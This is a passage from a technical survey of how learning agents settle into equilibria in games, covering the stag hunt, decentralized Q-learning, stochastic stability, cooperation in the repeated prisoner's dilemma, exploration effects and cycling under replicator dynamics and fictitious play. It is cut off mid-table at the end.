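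The equations also leave out randomness, because they follow the average update. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied Q-learners that update after collecting a batch of B interactions. The random part of each update is proportional to 1/√B, so a batch four times as large halves it. In their simulated stag hunt, pairs that started at the uncooperative equilibrium still moved to the cooperative one, and did so sooner with smaller batches. A basin calculated from the average update therefore predicts where learning goes first, but may not predict where it will be much later.

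### Larger games

The stag hunt has an exact boundary because a simple quantity stays constant along each path. Games with more agents or actions rarely have such a quantity. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) uses the payoffs to identify a capture region for a chosen pure equilibrium, a set of starting points from which the replicator dynamics must reach it. In two-action coordination games, this region can be made to cover the whole basin. In larger games it generally covers only part of the basin, but every path that starts in the basin enters the region in finite time. A simulation can therefore stop once the path enters the region.

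A forecaster can estimate a basin's size without mapping its boundary by drawing random starting points, simulating the learning rule from each and counting how many runs end at each outcome. If the true chance of an outcome is 16.1%, a thousand runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. That error doesn't depend on the number of agents, although each run takes longer in a larger game.

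Hakim and colleagues built a general method around this idea. They treat a game as a map from a distribution of starting points to a distribution over sink equilibria. They can compute the map directly when agents start from pure profiles. One player switches strategy at a time, and the probability of each possible switch is proportional to how much that player would gain.

Suppose one player hunts stag and the other hare. The stag hunter would gain 3 by switching and the hare hunter would gain 1, so the pair moves to all-hare with probability 3/4 and to all-stag with probability 1/4. If all four pure profiles are equally likely at the start, the chance of ending at all-stag is

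1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 37.5%

A quarter of these starts are already at all-stag, so the figure isn't comparable with the 16.1% for starts spread over the whole square. The 1/4 for a mismatched pair also depends on how the method models a switch. Hakim and colleagues describe these switching probabilities as the limit of noisy replicator dynamics as the noise becomes very small. Without noise, the replicator equation behaves differently near the same profile. If the stag hunter starts at 99% stag and the hare hunter at 1%, both end up hunting hare, because the hare hunter would have to start above about 23% stag for the pair to reach all-stag.

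In larger games, the chance of reaching a given sink from a profile is the average of the chances from the profiles it can move to, weighted by the probability of each move. This gives one linear equation per profile, and a computer can solve them together. Ties complicate the calculation because a player who would neither gain nor lose by switching has no incentive to do so but may drift. Hakim and colleagues give such moves a vanishingly small probability. If play can leave a group of profiles only through ties, it circulates inside the group for a very long time, so every profile there has the same odds of reaching each sink. The algorithm calculates how often play visits each profile in the group, then merges the group into one point and uses those frequencies to set the probabilities of leaving. It repeats this until every profile has a tie-free route to a sink, then ignores the remaining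 ties. Their worked example includes a pure Nash equilibrium that lies outside every sink because play eventually drifts away from it through a tie.

Hakim and colleagues use simulation for starting points in which agents randomise. In each step of their noisy dynamics, the players shift slightly towards their best replies and receive a small random push, and an action whose probability reaches zero is never played again. They tested games with random payoffs, 2 to 12 players and 2 to 12 actions per player. They drew starting points, usually uniformly from the mixed profiles, ran the dynamics several times from each, and recorded the sink reached. They kept sampling until the estimated distribution was within 1% of its final value in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. A laptop could reach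 this accuracy for what they call reasonably large games. Because the test compares an estimate with a later version of itself, it shows that they drew enough samples, but not that other learning rules would produce the same odds.

### Weakly acyclic games

When agents meet repeatedly or the environment has states, a forecaster can apply the same approach to whole policies. The worst obstacle, that agents might have no route to a pure equilibrium, cannot arise in a weakly acyclic game. In such a game, agents can reach an equilibrium from any profile of deterministic policies through some sequence of switches in which one agent at a time changes to a best reply. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, note that the class includes games in which all agents share the same reward and games with a potential that extends across states. It includes the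 stag hunt but not the letter game from the previous section, whose best replies go round a loop.

Agents may never reach an equilibrium even when a route to one exists. Suppose one agent hunts stag, the other hunts hare, and both always switch at the same time to the best reply to the other's current action. They will keep swapping actions forever. Decentralized Q-learning, which Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel introduced in 2017, avoids this with inertia, a fixed probability that an agent keeps its policy even when it has found a better one. Eventually only one of them switches, and the pair reaches an equilibrium.

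In the original algorithm, agents keep their policies fixed for an agreed period while they estimate the value of each action, and then may revise them. Yongacoglu and colleagues dropped the requirement that all agents revise at the same time. They replaced shrinking learning rates with constant ones, so that agents quickly discard data from before another agent's latest policy change, and proved that with suitable parameters, play is still at an equilibrium with high probability.

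### Gradual updates in the prisoner's dilemma

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, modified decentralized Q-learning and calculated how the change affects the odds of each equilibrium in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They simplified one-round memory further, so that an agent knows only whether both players cooperated in the previous round. That leaves four deterministic policies: always defect, always cooperate, grim trigger, and its reverse, which defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates otherwise. With two players, there are 16 policy profiles. The agents explore by taking a random action in a fixed fraction ε of rounds.

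Each agent keeps two tables of action values. It acts on one table, which stays fixed for a batch of K rounds, and uses those rounds to learn better values in the other. The learning rule, Expected SARSA, resembles Q-learning but values the next state by the average over the actions the agent will actually take there, including exploratory ones. At the end of the batch, the agent moves its acting values part of the way towards the newly learned ones:

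Q_acting ← (1 − α) Q_acting + α Q_learned

The agent skips this update with probability λ, called the inertia. If α = 1, the agent switches to its new best reply at once, as in the original algorithm, but if α is small, its preferred action may take many batches to change.

Martucci and colleagues proved that in weakly acyclic games, with large enough batches, the agents are eventually at an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired. With enough data, each agent learns which policy is the best reply to the others. Repeated partial updates then bring the values it acts on close enough to the values it has learned that it adopts that policy. Because of inertia, there is always some chance that one agent updates for as many batches as it needs while the others don't change. A chain of such moves leads to an equilibrium, and agents that have reached one tend to stay there. The proof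 works for any exploration rate strictly between 0 and 1, because the agents look for the best policy given that they will keep exploring.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibria depend on where the discount factor falls relative to two critical values. Permanent defection is the only equilibrium below the lower value and above the upper one. Between them, mutual grim trigger is also an equilibrium. The introduction to *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* describes cooperation as the unique equilibrium above the upper value, but the paper's Proposition 14 gives defection, and the best replies support the proposition. A very patient agent facing an exploring grim-trigger partner does best to cooperate even after a defection, since the partner might explore then and return them to mutual cooperation. The best reply to grim trigger is therefore to always cooperate, and the best reply to always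 cooperating is to always defect. Geng and colleagues also find, in a closely related game, that grim trigger becomes unstable when agents are very patient and rarely explore.

For the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and exploration in 10% of rounds, the formulas give a lower critical value of about 0.56, compared with 0.5 without exploration. The upper critical value is above 1, so it never applies. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 3.5, the upper value falls to about 0.99.

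Between the critical values, both equilibria are possible, and the odds depend on how the agents update. When α = 1 and all 16 starting profiles are equally likely, the chance of grim trigger is 1/4. The best reply to grim trigger is grim trigger, and the best reply to each of the other three policies is to always defect. In one of the 16 profiles, both agents start with grim trigger and keep it, which contributes 1/16. In six others, exactly one agent starts with it, and the outcome depends on who moves first. The other agent adopts grim trigger if it moves first, but if the grim-trigger agent moves first, it switches to always defecting. Each agent is equally likely to move first, so these six profiles contribute 3/16.

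Gradual updating can make one of these two outcomes more likely than the other. Suppose the first agent always defects and the second uses grim trigger, so they differ only in what they do after mutual cooperation. In that state, let g be the amount by which the first agent's acting value for defection exceeds its acting value for cooperation, and let h be the amount by which the second agent's acting value for cooperation exceeds its acting value for defection. Against a grim-trigger partner, the learned value of cooperation is higher by a. Against a partner that always defects, the learned value of defection is higher by b. With very small α and no inertia, the first agent's preference for defection moves smoothly from g towards −a and crosses zero after a time proportional to ln(1 + g/a). The second agent's preference for cooperation crosses zero after a time proportional to ln(1 + h/b).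 The pair therefore ends with grim trigger if g/a is less than h/b.

If g and h are both equally likely to take any value up to the same maximum, the chance of grim trigger from this starting profile is

a/(2b) when a ≤ b
1 − b/(2a) when a > b

The gaps a and b determine the probability of each outcome because an agent with more to gain from changing crosses zero sooner. With the usual payoffs and 10% exploration, b is 1.05. At a discount factor of 0.6, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is only slightly better than defecting, so a is about 0.28 and the chance of reaching grim trigger is about 13%. At 0.9, future rewards count for much more, so a is about 6.15 and the chance is about 91%. Immediate switching gives 50% at both discount factors. Slower updating therefore makes defection more likely at 0.6 and cooperation more likely at 0.9, although the equilibria and best replies are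 the same at either speed.

These formulas assume that the starting gaps are uniformly distributed. If the action values are uniformly distributed instead, as in the algorithm, small gaps are more common than large ones. The two figures then become about 17% and 89%, but the direction of the effect is the same.

Martucci and colleagues prove that, averaged over all 16 starting profiles, the chance of reaching grim trigger is between 1/16 and 3/4 for any α and λ strictly between 0 and 1. The lower bound is 1/16 because grim trigger is certain from only one profile, the one where both agents already use it. The upper bound is 3/4 because only permanent defection is reachable from the four profiles in which each agent uses either permanent defection or the reverse of grim trigger. The bounds are tighter when α and λ are close to zero. For the usual payoffs with 10% exploration, they are then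 about 11% to 52% at a discount factor of 0.6 and 24% to 65% at 0.9. Both ranges include the 25% for immediate switching, so the bounds alone don't show whether slower updating raises or lowers the overall chance of grim trigger.

Martucci and colleagues narrowed this down by running 2,000 simulations for each combination of two sets of payoffs and several discount factors, exploration rates and update speeds. At α = 1, the share reaching grim trigger matched the predicted 25%. As α approached zero, the share rose in one case to roughly 60%. The formula for the race between grim trigger and permanent defection predicted the results well for α up to about 1/2. Inertia had little effect when α was close to 0 or equal to 1, and a moderate effect in between. The simulated agents received exact action values instead of estimates from a finite batch, so the results do not measure how sampling noise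 would change these odds.

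## Finding how long the starting point keeps mattering

A basin of attraction shows where learning leads on average. Agents that keep exploring don't follow the average exactly, and an unlucky run of exploratory actions can carry them out of an equilibrium they reached long ago. Given enough time, they may visit every equilibrium repeatedly. A forecaster then needs to know what share of the time the agents will spend at each equilibrium, and how long before that share stops depending on where they started.

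### Counting mistakes

Foster and Young introduced stochastic stability, the standard tool for this problem, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990). An outcome is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time spent in it does not shrink to zero as random mistakes become rarer. They showed that a game can have several attractors, only one of which is stochastically stable.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) applied the idea to a finite population in which successful strategies spread and individuals occasionally switch strategies at random. Peyton Young published a similar analysis the same year. In both models, the outcome depends on how many of these random mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium.

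Suppose ten agents play the stag hunt together in every round. Each agent chooses the best reply to the share of the group that hunted stag in the previous round, but with a small probability ε it hunts the other animal by mistake. Stag is the best reply only when more than 3/4 of the group hunts it, which means at least eight of the ten. If everyone is hunting stag, three mistakes in the same round leave only seven stag hunters and the whole group switches to hare, whereas switching from everyone hunting hare to stag takes eight mistakes in the same round.

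Three given agents all err with probability ε³ and eight with probability ε⁸, so as ε shrinks, escape from all-hare becomes rarer much faster than escape from all-stag. The long-run share of time at all-stag is roughly 0.4ε⁵, which shrinks to zero with ε, so all-hare is the only stochastically stable outcome. With a mistake rate of 5%, the group spends about one round in seven million at all-stag, even though everyone earns more there.

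The average waits in this model follow from the binomial distribution. With 50 agents, leaving all-stag takes 13 mistakes and leaving all-hare takes 38.

| Group size and mistake rate | Average wait to leave all-stag | Average wait to leave all-hare |
|---|---|---|
| **10 agents, 5%** | 87 rounds | 620 million rounds |
| **10 agents, 1%** | 8,800 rounds | 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds |
| **50 agents, 5%** | 1.3 million rounds | 4 × 10³⁸ rounds |
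| **50 agents, 1%** | 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds | 9 × 10⁶⁴ rounds |

### When the wait is too long to matter

Fifty agents who err 1% of the time will take about 400 trillion rounds on average to switch from stag to hare. Over a million rounds, they will almost certainly stay at whichever equilibrium they started from. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) credits the economist Glenn Ellison with pointing out in 1993 that the time between switches can be extremely long.

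The wait is much shorter if agents interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 50 agents stand in a ring and each plays only with the agents on its left and right. Hunting stag is then the best reply only if both neighbours hunt stag. If two adjacent agents hunt hare by mistake in the same round, each sees the other hunting hare, so both continue, and the agents on either side of them switch to hare. Hare spreads by one agent in each direction per round and takes over the ring in 24 rounds. At a 1% mistake rate, some adjacent pair makes this mistake together about once in 200 rounds, so the wait falls from 400 trillion rounds to a few hundred at most. More generally, *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites later work by Ellison and by Naidu and Bowles, which found that waits can be shorter when most moves are between nearby states.

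Small groups also switch sooner, because the number of mistakes needed grows with group size. At a 1% mistake rate, ten agents leave all-stag after 8,800 rounds on average. Neither reply applies to a group that starts at all-hare. In the ring, any two adjacent hare hunters are enough to bring hare back, and even ten agents take hundreds of millions of rounds to leave all-hare at a 5% mistake rate. The starting point therefore matters for much longer if the agents start at all-hare.

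Another objection is that mistakes may not be equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman proved in 1996 that, for any stable state of the mistake-free process, some choice of mistake rates makes the group spend nearly all its time there in the long run. In the group of ten, for example, if agents err with probability ε³ when the group is hunting stag and ε when it is hunting hare, the probability of leaving all-stag is of order ε⁹, against ε⁸ for leaving all-hare. The group therefore spends nearly all its time hunting stag.

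*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) gives a learning rule in which the mistake rate depends on the player's expected payoff. Each player holds a belief about the others' strategies, plays a near-best reply to it and occasionally tests it against what the others actually do. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random, and if it passes, the player still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(u). Here ξ is a small positive number, u is the player's expected payoff and f is an increasing function, so players who are doing well explore less.

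Yang and Wu proved that, as ξ shrinks, play concentrates on the approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest f(u) among the players. In the stag hunt, two agents with the same f end up at all-stag, where each earns 4, rather than all-hare, where each earns 3. If the players use different functions, the rule can favour the player whose f(u) is always lowest, because that player is the most likely to disrupt an equilibrium it does poorly in. Forecasting the long-run outcome therefore requires knowing when and how the agents explore, as well as their payoffs.

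### Q-learners that never stop exploring

A Q-learner usually changes its policy only after a run of unusual rewards reverses the order of two value estimates. Geng and colleagues analysed such reversals in the single-round stag hunt, using self-play so that one difference in estimates describes both agents. Let D be the estimated value of stag minus that of hare. With the payoffs used here and rare exploration, D moves towards about 1 while the agents prefer stag and towards about −3 while they prefer hare. To cause a switch, noise has to push D back to zero, which is three times as far from the hare equilibrium as from the stag equilibrium.

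Geng and colleagues found that the rate of switching falls exponentially as the batch of interactions behind each update grows, so the starting point matters for longer with larger batches. They also found that when exploration is rare and cooperation is risk-dominant, the agents spend more of their time cooperating. Hare is the risk-dominant choice in the stag hunt used here, so by the same reasoning the agents should spend more time at all-hare. The payoffs determine which equilibrium the agents favour once the starting point no longer matters.

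Meylahn and Schäfer studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, where the possible equilibria are permanent defection, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. They kept the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε constant, because an algorithm in use has to keep adapting to changes in its environment. Many studies of pricing algorithms instead let exploration fade to zero, which leaves the agents with whatever policies they have at that point. Meylahn and Schäfer measured occupation time, the fraction of rounds a pair of agents spends at each of the 256 policy profiles.

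They proved that if α is small enough, the agents keep returning, from any start, to every profile in which each agent's policy is the best reply to some policy. Exploration gives any finite sequence of actions some chance of occurring, so each agent will eventually act for many rounds as if it were following some particular policy, whatever its estimates are. Its partner then learns the best reply to that policy. The chance of this never falls below a fixed positive number, so it happens infinitely often.

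The proof covers only very small learning rates. Its upper bound on the learning rate depends on the smallest difference between the values of an agent's two actions, which can't exceed 1 in the paper's scaling. Even with a difference of 1, the bound would be about 0.0003 at a discount factor of 0.55, and lower at higher discount factors. The main simulations used learning rates between 0.1 and 0.2.

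Even if the agents return to a profile infinitely often, the share of time they spend there could be large or small. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that, for a small enough α, the occupation times settle to the same values from every start. They outline a possible proof that needs four conditions, and they could establish three. They don't know whether the fourth, a smoothness property of the learning process, holds.

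### A formula for when cooperation lasts

Meylahn and Schäfer also give a heuristic formula for predicting whether agents will spend more time cooperating or defecting. It compares how hard it is to leave permanent defection with how hard it is to leave win-stay, lose-shift. They exclude grim trigger because agents that explore soon end up defecting under it.

At each equilibrium, they calculate the gap between the values of the agent's two actions after each of the four possible previous rounds. The smallest of these gaps is where noise can most easily reverse the agent's preference, so they use it to measure how stable the equilibrium is. The size of the fluctuations matters too, but they ignore it on the grounds that the exploration rate is the same at every equilibrium. Win-stay, lose-shift has the larger smallest gap when the discount factor γ is above

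γ_c = 2(T + P − R − S) / { (1 − ε) [ 2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T) ] }

As an example, let T = 1, S = 0, P = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, so that agents choose the less-preferred action in 5% of rounds. With R = 0.8, an agent facing a permanent defector gains 0.1 by defecting in the 95% of rounds in which the partner defects, and 0.2 in the 5% in which it cooperates. The gap is therefore 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.105. (This leaves out a factor of 1 − γ that appears in every gap and doesn't affect the comparison.)

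Under win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap occurs after both agents cooperated or both defected. Cooperating then loses 0.195 immediately and gains about 0.554γ in the next round, because it makes mutual cooperation more likely. The policy is an equilibrium once the gain exceeds the loss, at γ = 0.35, but its gap doesn't reach 0.105 until γ = 0.54. The same calculation for lower values of R gives the other rows.

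| R | Gap under permanent defection | Gap under win-stay, lose-shift | Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium | Predicted to be more stable than defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 0.105 | 0.554γ − 0.195 | γ above 0.35 | γ above 0.54 |
| **0.7** | 0.110 | 0.468γ − 0.290 | γ above 0.62 | γ above 0.85 |
| **0.6** | 0.115 | 0.383γ − 0.385 | never | never (formula gives 1.31) |

Between the last two thresholds in each row, lasting cooperation is an equilibrium, but the formula predicts that the agents will defect most of the time.

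### Testing whether agents forget their start

Before testing the formula, Meylahn and Schäfer had to find settings in which the starting point stops mattering within a feasible simulation. They ran each setting for 200 million periods from ten starting points. One set all the action values as high as possible, and another set them as low as possible. Three used the values that belong to the three equilibria, and five were random. Meylahn and Schäfer judged that the starting point no longer mattered if the occupation times of the main profiles differed by less than 0.05 between every pair of runs.

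The boundary between settings that passed and settings that failed was sharp. The exploration rate needed to pass was roughly proportional to γ/α, so agents that learn half as fast need about twice as much exploration. At γ = 0.85, many runs switched back and forth between profiles, staying in each for a very long time, and their occupation times could be misleading even when they looked similar. Therefore, Meylahn and Schäfer used only learning and exploration rates of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for the main test. A few combinations at high discount factors were still borderline.

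They combined these rates with four discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85, 20 values of P and 19 values of R, giving 13,680 settings, and again ran each from ten starts. They tracked the three equilibria and two other common profiles, one in which both agents always cooperate and one in which both cooperate only after mutual defection. Depending on the learning and exploration rates, the agents spent 77% to 90% of the time in these five profiles on average. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared. They counted a setting as cooperative if the agents spent more than half of that time in the cooperative profiles.

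The formula's macro F1 scores ranged from about 0.85 to 0.95. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for cooperative settings and one for uncooperative settings, each of which penalises false alarms and missed cases. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. Moving the boundary in either direction lowered the score. Accuracy also fell at high discount factors, where 200 million periods may not have been enough.

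The result depends on what counts as cooperation. When Meylahn and Schäfer looked at actions instead of policies, the formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether the agents would both defect in most rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether they would both cooperate in at least half of them. Near the boundary, one agent often cooperates while the other defects for many rounds, so the formula predicts the end of widespread defection much more reliably than it predicts full cooperation.

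Outside a simulation, agents that meet once a second would need more than six years to play 200 million periods, and agents that meet once a minute would need about 380 years. The test shows only that the starting point no longer mattered by the end, and in some settings it may have stopped mattering much sooner. But with lower learning and exploration rates, it often still mattered after 200 million periods, and a forecaster would have to use the basins of attraction to predict the outcome.

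### Sampling noise and cooperation

Noise can also change the outcome on a shorter timescale. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) separates the effect of noise from that of the basins in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, using Expected SARSA, the learning rule in Martucci and colleagues' study.

When agents had perfect information and switched at once to their best replies, at most 4 of the 256 starting profiles (about 1.6%) led to mutual win-stay, lose-shift, whatever the payoffs, discount factor and exploration rate. When agents instead adjusted their action values gradually, still without sampling noise, up to 40–50% of random starts led to win-stay, lose-shift at a discount factor of 0.99, provided that the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1.

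Finally, they added noise by having the agents learn from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds. The share of runs at win-stay, lose-shift rose to over 80%, about twice the share without noise. The shares at permanent defection and grim trigger rose at first and then fell, which suggests that noise knocked agents out of these equilibria more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift. This took on the order of 100,000 rounds, compared with a million for agents that updated after every round. In further tests, many combinations of settings left nearly all runs at win-stay, lose-shift after two million rounds. Heavy exploration (ε = 0.3) kept cooperation low, while very little exploration made it slow to emerge.

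These results fit the later formula. For the two sets of payoffs in the study, it gives critical discount factors of about 0.90 and 0.63 at ε = 0.1, both below the 0.99 that Barfuss and Meylahn used. The formula is for Q-learning, so the exact values for Expected SARSA are slightly different. Noise favours whichever equilibrium is harder to leave, which in these games was the cooperative one. It would favour the non-cooperative one in the prisoner's dilemma when γ is below the critical value, and in the stag hunt used here.

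### Raising and lowering exploration

Changing the exploration rate can also move agents to another equilibrium, as with the two stag hunters who switched to hare when the temperature rose and kept hunting hare when it fell back to zero. A change that persists after the setting returns to its old value is called hysteresis. Leonardos and Piliouras explain why the agents don't return by mapping the resting points of learning at every level of exploration and checking whether those points form a single connected surface.

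In the stag hunt, the surface has a gap. If both agents hunted stag with the same probability, between 1/2 and 3/4, hare would earn more. A softmax learner at rest chooses the better of two actions more than half of the time, so the agents would have to hunt stag less than half of the time, a contradiction. At any temperature, a shared resting point must therefore lie either above 3/4 or below 1/2. Once the points above 3/4 disappear, the agents drop to the one below 1/2, which moves smoothly to all-hare as the temperature falls again. Agents that started at all-hare would also return to it.

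Leonardos and Piliouras show that enough exploration by one agent has the same effect. If the partner always hunts stag, the exploring agent earns 1 more from stag than from hare, so it hunts stag with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)), where T is its temperature. When T rises above about 0.91, this probability falls below 3/4, and a partner that doesn't explore switches to hare. The exploring agent switches too when its temperature comes down.

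The outcome is less predictable when the agents prefer different equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, both agents want to choose the same action, but they disagree about which. In the version that Leonardos and Piliouras use, the agents earn 1.5 and 1 if both choose the first action, 1 and 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. If the first agent explores heavily while the second does not, the second faces a nearly random partner and does better with the second action. The first agent then adopts that action too as it stops exploring. If the roles are reversed, both end up choosing the first action. In each case, the agent that explores less gets the equilibrium it prefers. In the simulations, the same exploration schedule for the first agent led to different outcomes depending on the second agent's schedule.

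Leonardos and Piliouras also proved that for any number M, however large, a temporary period of exploration multiplies every agent's final payoff by at least M in some games and divides it by at least M in others. This holds for a range of starting points, and even if only one agent explores.

Heavy exploration can erase the effect of the starting point. Leonardos and Piliouras simulated a two-player potential game with ten actions per player, starting runs near each of the 100 pure strategy profiles. The runs first settled at different outcomes. As exploration rose, they all approached random play, and as it fell again, they all reached the same outcome, which was the best one in this game.

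Some competitive games have no hysteresis of this kind. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, studied softmax Q-learners in networks of games where the players' payoffs, suitably weighted, always add up to zero. They proved that if every agent explores, learning has a single resting point and approaches it exponentially fast from any start in which every action has some chance of being chosen. Their equation implies that a measure of the distance to this point shrinks at least as fast as exp(−Tt), where t is time and T is the lowest temperature of any agent. Halving the lowest temperature therefore at most doubles the time needed, under this bound, for the starting point's influence to fade. If some agents don't explore, learning may never settle and can end in a cycle.

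## Checking whether learning cycles

The odds of reaching an outcome mean little if learning never converges. Matching pennies is one of the smallest games in which this happens. The agent and its opponent each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 from the opponent if their choices match and loses 1 to the opponent if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

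Let x be the agent's probability of heads and y the opponent's. Heads earns the agent 4y − 2 more than tails, and earns the opponent 4x − 2 less. Under the replicator dynamics,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)
dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2)

Suppose the agent starts at x = 0.8 and the opponent at y = 0.5. The opponent gains by avoiding heads, so y falls. Tails is then better for the agent, so x falls as well. Once x is below 1/2, heads is better for the opponent, so y rises, and the two players keep adjusting to each other in this way.

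The cycling never ends, because the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant. The logarithm of x(1 − x) changes at the rate (1 − 2x)(4y − 2), and the logarithm of y(1 − y) changes at the opposite rate, so the changes cancel. The product is 0.04 at this starting point and 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the agents can't reach the equilibrium. Instead, they follow a closed loop, with each probability swinging between 0.2 and 0.8. From x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, they would follow a smaller loop, between 0.4 and 0.6. No run settles, but the starting point permanently determines the size of the loop.

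### Poincaré recurrence

A system is Poincaré recurrent if, from almost every starting point, its path returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. The path need not repeat exactly, although it does in matching pennies.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that learning is recurrent in a two-player zero-sum game if the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions and the players learn in continuous time by a regularised rule. Under such a rule, an agent adds up what each action would have earned so far and chooses the policy that maximises the expected total minus a penalty, which usually favours mixed policies. Different penalties give different rules, including the replicator dynamics, and the two players need not use the same rule.

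The proof tracks the differences between the accumulated payoffs of each player's actions. Learning moves any set of starting points through the space of these differences without changing the set's volume, and a conserved quantity like the product above keeps every path bounded. A set that keeps its volume and stays within a bounded region must eventually overlap its earlier positions. The result also covers networks of agents who play zero-sum games with their neighbours, again provided that some equilibrium uses every action.

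Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in a two-player zero-sum game where no equilibrium uses every action, players gradually stop using the actions that appear in no equilibrium and keep shifting among the rest. Play converges only when the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

### Finite steps turn the loop into a spiral

Near its equilibrium, matching pennies behaves like a simpler game in which the agent picks a number x and earns xy, while the opponent picks y and earns −xy. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

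x ← x + ηy
y ← y − ηx

The new squared distance from equilibrium is (x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)², which equals (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005, so the distance doubles in about 139 steps, or a little over two laps.

Probabilities are bounded, so in matching pennies the spiral ends up near the boundary, where each agent gives one action a probability close to 1 most of the time. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier proofs of this for multiplicative weights in zero-sum games. Play approaches the boundary and fluctuates irregularly there, even if the equilibrium gives every action a positive probability.

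### When averages settle

Average play can approach equilibrium even when play itself does not. In matching pennies under the replicator dynamics, let x and y be the agent's and the opponent's probabilities of playing heads. Then ln(x/(1 − x)) changes at the rate 4y − 2. Since x returns to its starting value after a full cycle, 4y − 2 averages zero over that cycle, so the opponent's average probability of heads is exactly 1/2. The same argument gives 1/2 for the agent.

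A broader result uses regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned on average by always playing its best fixed action against the same opponent. A no-regret rule brings regret to zero or below in the long run. If both players of a zero-sum game use such rules, each eventually earns nearly as much as it could have earned against the other's average policy. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, neither can gain more than the sum of the two regrets by deviating from the pair of average policies, so that pair is close to an equilibrium.

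Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in two-action zero-sum games, policies trained with gradient steps of a fixed size spiral away from equilibrium while average regret shrinks to zero, so the players' average policies approach equilibrium. A trainer who keeps only the latest policies gets one point on the spiral. To use the average, the trainer has to save policies throughout training and draw one at random for each round.

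### Shapley's game

When the players' interests are not fully opposed, even the average may not settle. The standard example is the letter game from earlier with simpler payoffs. The agent earns 1 if it matches its partner's letter, the partner earns 1 if it picks the letter after the agent's, and all other payoffs are 0. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) notes that the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each letter a third of the time. Each then earns 1/3 on average.

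Shapley used this game to test fictitious play, in which each player counts the other's past actions and plays the best reply to their frequencies. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts the history. George Brown proposed the rule in 1949 for computing equilibria of zero-sum games, and in 1951 Julia Robinson proved that average payoffs in those games converge to their equilibrium values. In 1964 Shapley showed that this convergence does not extend to all games. According to *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022), the rule reaches the equilibrium of Shapley's game only from certain starting conditions.

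From other starts, the players go round the six-profile loop, and each stay at a profile is longer than the last. This is because a player switches only when the count for a newer action catches up with the count for an older one, which keeps growing. If each stay lasts r times as long as the one before, the switching conditions reduce to r³ = r² + 1, so r is about 1.47 and each lap takes about 9.9 times as long as the previous one. The most recent lap therefore always makes up most of the rounds played, and the share of rounds in which a player has chosen a given letter keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

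Under the replicator dynamics, play approaches the same loop, staying longer and longer at each corner. Biggar and Papadimitriou, in their paper on stable cycles, explain that matching pennies is different because its loop has only four profiles. Laps around a four-profile loop take equal time, so no single lap dominates the average. They cite Krishna and Sjöström's result that, in a two-player game whose equilibrium uses every action, averages fail to converge whenever fictitious play follows a loop of more than four profiles.

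They also give an efficient test of whether a loop is stable. For each switch in the loop, a matrix converts the players' accumulated payoffs at the start of a stay into those at its end. Multiplying the matrices gives the effect of a whole lap. The loop is stable if this product has a single largest eigenvalue (the factor by which repeated laps stretch the payoffs) and the matching pattern of payoffs makes the players visit every profile in order, spending a positive amount of time at each. In Shapley's game, this eigenvalue is the 9.9 calculated above. The same loops pass the test under the replicator dynamics and a continuous version of fictitious play.

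### Can any learning rule avoid cycles?

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that no dynamic in a very general class converges to equilibrium in every game. The class includes every continuous, deterministic rule that determines the players' later mixed profiles from their current one alone. The players need not act independently or even try to raise their payoffs.

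Under their strict definition, a dynamic converges if its chain recurrent profiles are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game. A profile is chain recurrent if the dynamic can return to it with the help of small jumps, no matter how small the jumps are required to be. Resting points and profiles on a cycle both qualify.

The proof uses a game that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
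|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent picks B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Agent picks C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

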